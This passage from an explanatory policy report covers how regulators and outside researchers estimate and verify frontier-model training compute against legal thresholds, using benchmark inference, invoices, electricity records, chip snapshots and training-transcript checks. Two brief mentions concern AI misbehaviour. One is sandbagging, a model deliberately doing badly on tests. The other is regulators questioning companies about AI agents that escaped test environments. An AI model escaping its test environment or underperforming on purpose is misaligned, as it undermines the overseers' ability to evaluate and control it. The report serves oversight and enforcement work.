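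The results differ by 9 per cent. Utilisation is the only input that is largely a guess. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical, which gives a hardware-based result between 5.8 and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That whole range is far below the systemic-risk threshold and well above the one for general-purpose models, so the uncertainty has no legal effect.

### A closed model: Grok 4

For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI had no chip-hours from the developer. It took what it knew about the training of Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled this up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. With the chip's 16-bit peak speed, that gives:

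C = (246 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × U = 8.8 × 10^26 × U

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Given the chip-hours, this implies 57 per cent utilisation, which is above the typical range. Measured against the chips' 8-bit peak, utilisation would be 29 per cent, so the compute and chip-hour figures are easier to reconcile if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work.

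| Assumption about utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 57 per cent throughout | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 40 per cent throughout | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 40 per cent for half the hours, 10 per cent for the other half | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The last row allows for a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which chips generating text run well below their usual training speed. Utilisation alone changes the result by a factor of 2.3.

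The chip-hours are probably an even weaker input. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that its own estimate is significantly uncertain. Epoch's mid-2025 list put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Grok 4's training compute only about 9 per cent larger. That increase is strangely small for a run Epoch describes as scaled up, so the two figures may be based on different assumptions.

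Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, cost $490 million and caused 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. It calculated all three figures from the same 246 million chip-hours, so they aren't independent evidence, and an error in the hours would affect each of them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives 72,816 tons for the emissions, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

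Even so, the estimate is good enough for some purposes. The lowest figure in the table is 22 times the European threshold, but only about twice the American one. The total would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 if utilisation averaged 25 per cent and xAI used fewer than 112 million chip-hours, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model in question and takes the median across benchmarks.

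Estimating compute from benchmark scores becomes less precise as scores approach 100 per cent, because the curve relating score to compute flattens. On a hypothetical benchmark, doubling training compute from 10^25 FLOP might raise the score from 88 to 93 per cent, while doubling it from 10^26 FLOP might raise the score only from 98 to 99 per cent. At that level, a one-point difference, which could easily be noise or the result of different prompting, would double the compute estimate. Using many benchmarks helps only if some of them are still hard for the model.

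Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. In one test, it left out three Llama models at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
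| Llama 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The two models closest to the European threshold, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 70B, were both below it, but the method placed both above it. The example model's pre-training compute lies between theirs.

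For video models, which have no standard benchmarks, Epoch AI used a looser comparison. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for Movie Gen. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judged that these models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP but gave no figure for either.

### The proposal to use performance for enforcement

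Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same inference. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's loss, and the loss predicts benchmark scores. Reversing the two steps gives an estimate of pre-training compute from scores alone, without confidential information. A regulator could use these estimates to spot-check models whose providers report figures clearly below the threshold, or to look for undeclared models.

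Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works only if models turn compute into performance at about the same rate. A distilled model can score far better than its own training compute would predict, and better data and training methods have a similar effect. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but a curve fitted to one year's models soon becomes out of date. For this reason, Epoch did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, expecting the estimate to be too high.

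Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, because part of their performance comes from computation after training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. The paper calls this figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, so that method doesn't cover many of the models a regulator would most want to check.

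A comparison in the *AI Index* suggests how large the error in benchmark-based estimates could be. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, so an estimate based on those benchmarks would give the two models about the same compute. But training a model of OLMo's size on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/87 of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

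All these effects make a model appear to have used more compute than it did, so they would mostly lead a regulator to suspect innocent providers. A provider could cause the opposite error by deliberately making its model do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Few providers would do this with a commercial model, because customers compare the same scores.

The Commission could improve on Epoch AI's version of the method by fitting curves to the figures it obtains from providers, including figures for recent models whose compute outsiders don't know. It would still need separate curves for distilled and reasoning models, and it might not have data on enough models of either kind to fit them.

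### Comparing estimates with what developers said

A better test would compare Epoch AI's estimates for closed models with figures the developers published later. No developer of a leading closed model appears to have published a training compute total that would allow this, but three partial comparisons are possible.

Epoch AI used GPT-4.5's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times that of GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the company had been "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.3 times the benchmark-based estimate. OpenAI may have missed that aim, and Tootoonchian may not have meant operations. But in September 2025 Epoch AI used an illustrative pre-training cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5, which would buy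 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. The benchmark-based estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three, and it would have put the model below the Californian threshold instead of above it.

Statements by another company, Inflection, give some support to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5, the newer and better model, had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. In that case GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 per cent more than Epoch AI's estimate. The support is weak because Inflection presumably had to estimate GPT-4's compute too.

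DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case in which a developer's later disclosure can be used to check an outside estimate, although only for one stage of training. Judging by DeepSeek's published settings, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning was about three times too high, if not more. Because that stage was small, the error would have made the estimate of the model's total compute only 12 to 19 per cent too high.

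These cases are too few to establish a general bias, and the errors go in both directions. But they suggest that estimates are normally off by a factor of two or three when the developer has not disclosed the main inputs.

### Why newer models may use less compute

Outside estimators cannot safely fill in missing figures by assuming that each new flagship model used more compute than the last. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch gave no exact figures.

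Its explanation starts with how developers divided compute between pre-training and post-training. Until about September 2024, most used around a hundred times as much for pre-training. New reasoning techniques then made scaling up post-training at least as useful as scaling up pre-training by the same factor, and tripling the smaller stage takes much less compute. OpenAI could therefore get better results from a smaller model. Post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were putting pressure on the company to release something soon.

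The finding covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total spending on GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included, because the company's annual research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers couldn't keep expanding post-training so quickly without it becoming a large part of total training compute.

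The case also weakens Epoch AI's earlier argument that GPT-4.1 used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had reasoned that it did because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. GPT-5 met both conditions and probably still used less compute than GPT-4.5. The argument is therefore weak, but its conclusion may well be right, since 10^25 FLOP is only a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

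### The decline of disclosure

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It labels nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. It cites a total announced by the developer for only one model, Inflection-2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 has a high-precision estimate.

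Disclosure has probably declined since then. According to Stanford HAI, several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from those three companies, have no published parameter count, dataset size or training time, and American developers have not directly reported their training compute in recent years. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

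In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. No closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a published compute estimate. The lack of estimates also makes forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count a model only if the developer announces it and discloses enough to estimate its compute.

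Researchers can still estimate how much compute a whole company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* compares five leading developers this way. It is hard to work out one model's training compute from these totals, because companies may use most of their research compute for experiments. A company may also not use all the chips it owns. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

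Outside estimators can also use financial filings. Denain and Wu took the research compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their January 2026 stock market listing documents. A developer's research compute spending over the right period sets a rough ceiling on what it spent on its final training runs. Estimators must assume which period to use, and Denain and Wu matched spending to models released one quarter later.

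### How a regulator could use the estimates

Outside estimates work best for models far above a threshold. Grok 4 would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if Epoch AI's figure were 31 times too high. If the provider of such a model had not notified the Commission, the estimate would be a strong reason to ask for the provider's own calculation.

Outside estimates are much less useful close to the threshold. Epoch AI's list gives compute estimates for 25 models, and 12 of these are at most 2.2 times the 10^25 threshold. If any of the 12 was estimated with the benchmark method, an error of that method's average size could mean the model is actually below the threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are probably below the threshold but cannot rule out. A regulator could reasonably question the providers of all 34 models, but it could not treat the estimates as proof that any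 provider had broken the law.

Epoch AI also finds models by searching new releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. A large model that a company trains and keeps for internal use won't appear in any of those places.

If the provider of the example model published its active parameter count and token count, Epoch AI could calculate 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP and grade the estimate "Confident", which would allow for anything from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25. The pre-training figure would be correct, but an outsider could not tell that the provider had discarded 3 trillion tokens of synthetic text and 4 trillion tokens of rollouts. The computation that takes the model over the threshold would appear only in the records of the provider or of a company that supplied its chips or data.

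## What a regulator can check with documents and third parties

A provider can mislead a regulator about training compute by reporting too low a figure or by not declaring a training run. If the true total is just above a threshold, a small understatement is enough to avoid exceeding it. The European threshold is exceeded only above 10^25 FLOP, and the example model's total is 1.084 × 10^25, so its provider would have to hide only 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 8 per cent of the total.

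To find undeclared runs, a regulator must know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Regulators could also map large clusters from company announcements and chip sales and, as a last resort, from satellite images or electricity monitoring. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. The example model's developer needs only 8,192 H100s to pass the European threshold in about nine weeks, including the generation of synthetic data, so such a rule would not cover its cluster.

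### The European powers

A regulator can start checking a declared figure with documents the provider should already have. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include the compute figure, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. This duty also applies to models below 10^25 FLOP, except some open-source models, so the Commission can ask for the compute figure even if the provider has decided that it doesn't need to notify anyone.

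Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation from the provider, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover token counts, job logs and invoices. The provider has to answer, but the article doesn't mention cloud companies, chip makers or electricity suppliers, so the Commission can't use it to get records from them directly.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can do this for any general-purpose model, including one that its provider claims is below the systemic-risk threshold. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, evaluators may get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can request all the access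 that the provider's own employees have, and more.

With the weights and the code, evaluators could count the example model's active parameters (N in the 6ND formula) and confirm that each training token took 420 billion operations. They could not read the number of tokens (D) from the weights, and the regulation does not list training records among the things they may see. D therefore has to come from the provider's logs, which the Commission can request under Article 91.

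Under Article 101, the fine for a missed notification, up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, also applies to providers that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for failures over information requests, but Article 101 contains no such limit. A provider therefore takes a much greater risk by submitting a doubtful calculation in reply to a request than by keeping it in its own files.

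Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of a false figure.

The AI Office also gained inspection powers in July 2026. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep documents. But these powers concern certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and Articles 91 and 92 give no equivalent powers over the model itself. Officials inspecting a chatbot might come across training records. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which may cover a compute check, but nobody appears to have tested this.

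### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have used only its power to request information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, such as evaluating models and mitigating risks.

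All the companies had replied by November and the AI Office was studying the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. None of the reported questions from August or November was about training compute, and there were no reports of an evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine.

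Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Compute notifications also depend on self-reporting, and journalists are much less likely to discover a missing notification than a break-in at another company.

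The AI Office also has few people for detailed checks. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission plans to place more trust in companies that have signed the Code of Practice and to send more requests to those that have not. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but signatories can miscount their compute as easily as other companies can.

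### California, New York and Illinois

None of the three state laws appears to give officials an express power to test a developer's compute figure. Officials in New York and Illinois could ask for the figure in large developers' disclosure statements. Yearly independent audits start in Illinois in 2028, and an auditor with access to the training records could in principle check the figure.

However, these checks reach only companies that already accept that the law covers them, and such a company has the same duties whether it used 2 × 10^26 or 3 × 10^26 operations. The count matters for a company that puts its total just below 10^26, but such a company has no auditor. A state attorney general could sue it and demand its training records through the court, but would first need some reason to suspect it.

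California's Department of Technology could use its yearly review of the definitions to recommend letting officials see the compute calculation of any company above, say, a third of the threshold.

### Recalculating both estimates

An inspector with the provider's documents would start by redoing the provider's calculations. The Commission lets providers choose between two estimation methods, so the inspector may have to request the inputs for the other one. Comparing the two estimates reveals ordinary mistakes, such as using total instead of active parameters, or counting a dataset once when the developer trained on it several times.

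The comparison is much less useful against a provider that falsifies its inputs carefully. If the example model's provider claimed 16 trillion pre-training tokens instead of 18 trillion, its total would be exactly 10^25 FLOP. The inspector would divide the lower pre-training figure by the 5.3 million chip-hours and find a utilisation of 36 per cent instead of 40, which is normal. Even a claim of 9 trillion tokens would imply 20 per cent, at the bottom of the usual range for training.

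Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the information. They suggest treating a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They also note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes a gap harder to attribute to fraud.

A tenfold limit on mismatches is too loose to enforce a threshold. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP based on its token count but its chip-hours implied 8 × 10^25, the mismatch would be less than tenfold, even though the model would probably be far above the European threshold.

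The limit could also catch an honest provider. The Commission's estimate for a model that is almost certainly Meta's Llama 3.2 1B was about ten times the 6ND figure, mainly because the Commission assumed far too high a utilisation. There is no sign that Meta misreported anything.

A smaller mismatch can be better evidence if the reported figures are physically impossible. Suppose the example model's provider reported its true pre-training compute, 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 2 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours would give 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is lower by a factor of only 2.7. But even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed no more than 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Unless the provider used 8-bit arithmetic, at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

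An inspector would do better to ask for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and then check it against measured utilisation and logs. A provider's failure to explain a gap is much stronger evidence of misreporting than the size of the gap. Close to a threshold, even a factor of two is too wide a margin, because a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used twice that without being asked to explain.

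### Electricity

The inspector can also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, including servers and cooling. At that rate, pre-training the example model would take about 6.7 gigawatt-hours. If the meters showed 12 gigawatt-hours for the same run, the provider would have to account for about 4.2 million more chip-hours.

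The energy figure in the technical documentation may be useless for checking the compute figure. If a provider doesn't know its energy consumption, Annex XI allows it to base the energy figure on the computational resources used, and *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this. The energy figure will then agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong. The inspector therefore needs to ask how the provider obtained the energy figure and, if possible, to see meter readings or the data centre's electricity bill.

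Erben and colleagues point out that the energy data must be detailed enough, and suggest companies' environmental reports as another source. A company's annual total would rarely be precise enough to check one model. The 2 trillion tokens in the earlier example would take about 0.74 gigawatt-hours, which a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses in under seven and a half hours. Electricity data can reveal a large run that is missing from the chip records, but it can't show whether the chips were training, generating text or doing something else.

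### Invoices and cloud records

Invoices are better evidence of chip-hours because another company issued them and had a reason to get them right. Cloud companies also record how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected, and some can measure the data traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues suggest using such records to estimate how much computation a customer had available and to recognise large training runs. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks would be a strong sign of a large training run.

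The same records include a lot of work that the provider doesn't have to report. Suppose the developer of the example model rented all its chips from one cloud company and used another 1.4 million chip-hours on small experiments and evaluations. Operations are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work on the cluster | H100-hours | Operations performed | Operations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.5 million | 1.60 | 1.60 |
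| Abandoned pre-training run | 0.88 million | 1.26 | – |
| Pre-training | 5.3 million | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| Generating rollouts | 2.36 million | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.59 million | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Experiments and evaluations | 1.4 million | 2.00 | – |
| **Total** | **15.0 million** | **14.10** | **10.84** |

The invoice would show only the 15 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 5.3 × 10^25 operations in that time. If the inspector assumed 40 per cent utilisation throughout, the estimate would be 2.1 × 10^25, twice the reported figure, even though the provider had reported everything correctly.

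The inspector has to know what each job was for to get from the ceiling to the reportable total, and mostly has to rely on the developer for that information. If the developer relabelled its rollouts as evaluations, the reported total would fall to exactly 10^25 FLOP and the invoice would stay the same. Data traffic might help a cloud company distinguish weight updates from text generation, but rollouts and evaluations both consist of generating text.

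The timing of jobs could help distinguish training rollouts from evaluations, since rollouts usually alternate with weight updates and evaluations don't have to. An inspector could ask for the job scheduler's logs and look for this pattern. The developer chose the job names in those logs, but it would be harder to disguise when each job ran and which saved weights it loaded.

A ceiling is most useful when it falls below the reporting threshold. Even at full 16-bit speed, a developer would need at least 2.8 million H100-hours to perform 10^25 operations. If complete records showed fewer hours, a developer that trained in 16-bit numbers could not have passed the threshold with its own computation, and the inspector would need to check only any synthetic data it had bought.

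The records also have to be complete. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could split its training among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the work. An inspector could look for missing suppliers by comparing the invoices with the company's accounts. The accounts may also show payments to another AI company for generated text, which the inspector could use to help check the token count for synthetic data.

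### Private data centres and data centres abroad

A developer that owns its data centre doesn't receive an invoice for chip-hours. If it belongs to the same group as a cloud company, it formally has an outside supplier, but Erben and colleagues note that the supplier's records are then less valuable as independent evidence. The inspector would have to rely on the developer's own logs, chip purchase records and electricity bills.

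Purchase records give only a very loose upper limit on training compute. If the example model's developer had owned its 8,192 H100s for six months, the chips could have performed about 5.1 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, nearly five times the reported total. The developer could truthfully say it used the rest of the time to serve customers or train other models. The records would be more useful for showing that a developer had more chips than it declared.

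Location is another obstacle. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. The estimate counts data centres, not chips, so the share of large training runs outside Europe could be quite different. For sites outside Europe, European officials would need cooperation from another government, such as that of the United States, or have to try to enforce EU law abroad.

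A data centre's location outside the EU matters less for checks that use the provider's documents. Article 91 applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they trained them, and a provider can send invoices for a data centre in Texas as easily as for one in Finland. Foreign location is mainly a problem if the regulator wants to get records directly from the cloud company or visit the site.

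Erben and colleagues propose that providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. A cloud company could send a signed statement of chip-hours straight to the AI Office, so that the provider could not edit it. The Commission could encourage this by asking fewer follow-up questions of providers that arrange it. But a provider with something to hide would probably not volunteer, and a missing statement would prove little, because the cloud company would not be obliged to provide one.

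### The developer's public statements

Developers also describe their models in technical papers, model cards, talks and stock market filings. A regulator can check these against the developer's report for discrepancies, since a company may want to understate the size of a training run to regulators and exaggerate it to investors. If the example model's provider reported 16 trillion tokens to the Commission but had published a paper giving 18 trillion, it would have to explain the difference.

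A contradiction between reported figures is a reason to request the logs, but it doesn't prove that a report is false, because the explanation may be innocent. For example, the 54 days given for the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B account for only about two-thirds of Meta's reported chip-hours, probably because they cover only part of the run. Companies also round figures and use phrases such as "up to 9 trillion tokens".

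Several of the largest developers are among the companies that disclose least, so public statements help little with their models. An inspector can use outside estimates instead, but near a threshold these are too imprecise to show that a provider's figure is wrong.

### Employees and other informants

Employees may know things that the documents can't show. An engineer who ran the reinforcement learning would know whether 2.36 million chip-hours were used for rollouts or evaluations, and whether the final model used weights from a supposedly abandoned run.

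The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office's ordinary complaints tool is not anonymous and does not cover model providers' duties. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, but they will seldom know how much compute the provider used.

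Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues leave open whether regulators need further protections for this purpose, but would want any scheme to also cover employees of cloud companies. Many of the engineers who train large models work in the United States and might have to rely on American law if their employer fired them.

A tip is most useful when it identifies a document. If an engineer named a training job or an internal spreadsheet, the AI Office could request the job's records or the spreadsheet from the provider under Article 91, and the provider would risk a fine if it withheld or altered them. The office would have to word the request broadly enough to avoid exposing the engineer.

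Informants can also be wrong. In a large company, the people who generate synthetic data may never see the pre-training logs, and few engineers will know the Commission's counting rules. Someone who worked on the example model's abandoned run might sincerely report that the provider hid 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, when the rules appear to let the provider leave that compute out.

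## Technical proof that a training run was as reported

Most of the documents a regulator can check come from the provider under investigation, which could understate its token count and still produce normal-looking paperwork. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the computation itself, such as the model's weights at successive points in training or the current a chip draws.

### Snapshots, transcripts and replay

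*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed design that begins with the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory. It then calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change completely if a single number were different. The chip either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the regulator trusts.

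The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number the software uses to generate the starting weights.

An inspector later chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript that led to them. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector replays only samples. For each sample, the inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the data in the transcript, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. To protect the developer's secrets, the replay takes place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

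Replay works because the data and settings almost exactly determine the weights. It also tests the inputs to 6ND, since the architecture determines the number of active parameters (N) and the tokens processed in each step of the transcript add up to the total (D). If the transcript goes back to random starting weights and the replayed samples match, the inspector has good evidence for the reported pre-training compute.

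Governments would also need a register of who owns each chip. Shavit noted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The firmware can't easily distinguish a neural network from a climate model, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### How many chips to inspect

The number of chips to inspect, s, depends on the chance, q, that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run:

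q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

s ≥ (M / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip can do per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The first part of q is therefore the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot between inspections, where f is the number of snapshots per day and M is the number of days between inspections. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, this chance is 95 per cent.

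The chance that all s chips lack evidence is (1 − q)^s, and the second formula keeps this below 1 − p, where p is the regulator's desired detection probability. The factor M/T accounts for several rounds of inspection during a long run.

Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detection, assuming H100s running at full speed. His figures match a run that lasts a year.

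| Size of run (FLOP) | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. However, a snapshot proves that a run passed H only if the chip saved it after the run had done so. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H, so a regulator that wanted to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP would have to set H at 5 × 10^24. For a developer with 8,192 H100s, like the example model's, this would require about 124 inspections a year. At 40 per cent utilisation instead of 100, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chip-days, and about 50 inspections would be enough.

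Shavit also estimated the work of monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the combined speed of the world's chips, so a fixed threshold takes more inspections to enforce every year.

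Chip inspections are mainly useful for finding undeclared runs. If a provider has declared a model, the inspector can start from the finished weights and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced them.

### Checking a transcript without replaying all of it

The replay stage builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed that developers save weights, data records and settings during training to prove that they own a model. Other researchers soon found ways to produce false records that passed the original checks. A regulator also needs a stricter test than an owner does, because a company avoiding the law might spend more on false records than on the training itself.

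Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to calculate its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

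The inspector then tests whether the model trained on the declared data at the times given in the transcript. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage gradually fades. The inspector can measure it with forward passes on 1 per cent of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, without any replay. For the example model's pre-training, that would be about 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 69,000 H100-hours.

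"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" reports experiments mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It also reports tests on published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The tests exposed training transcripts that joined two different runs together or contained invented checkpoints. They also detected data that the developer falsely claimed to have used, even when it made up only 5 per cent of a training segment.

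Under a compute threshold, a dishonest developer is more likely to leave out data it trained on than to report data it didn't use. The memorisation test can't detect this because the inspector doesn't have the hidden data. In experiments, Choi and colleagues added unreported data to one segment of training, either 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent of computer code. The weights changed unusually far in that segment, and replaying it confirmed the discrepancy. Smaller additions can escape these checks, and the researchers don't claim that their method is secure against every attack.

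An inspector can calculate how many segments of a transcript to replay. If a tenth of the segments are false, replaying 22 at random has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false one. If the example model's pre-training were divided into 1,000 segments, replaying 22 of them would take about 117,000 H100-hours, or 2.2 per cent of the original run. At $2 an hour, this would cost roughly $230,000, which is affordable for a regulator that already has reason to doubt a figure.

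The experiments were much smaller than the example model's pre-training run. Training the GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth as much compute.

### Why two chips give different answers

Replaying a training run is complicated because two chips can perform the same calculation and get slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, a GPU may split a long sum into thousands of parts and combine them in a pattern specific to that hardware. The small differences grow over many training steps.

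An inspector can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough, but a false transcript may then also be close enough. Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance, and researchers have made a lot of progress towards it:

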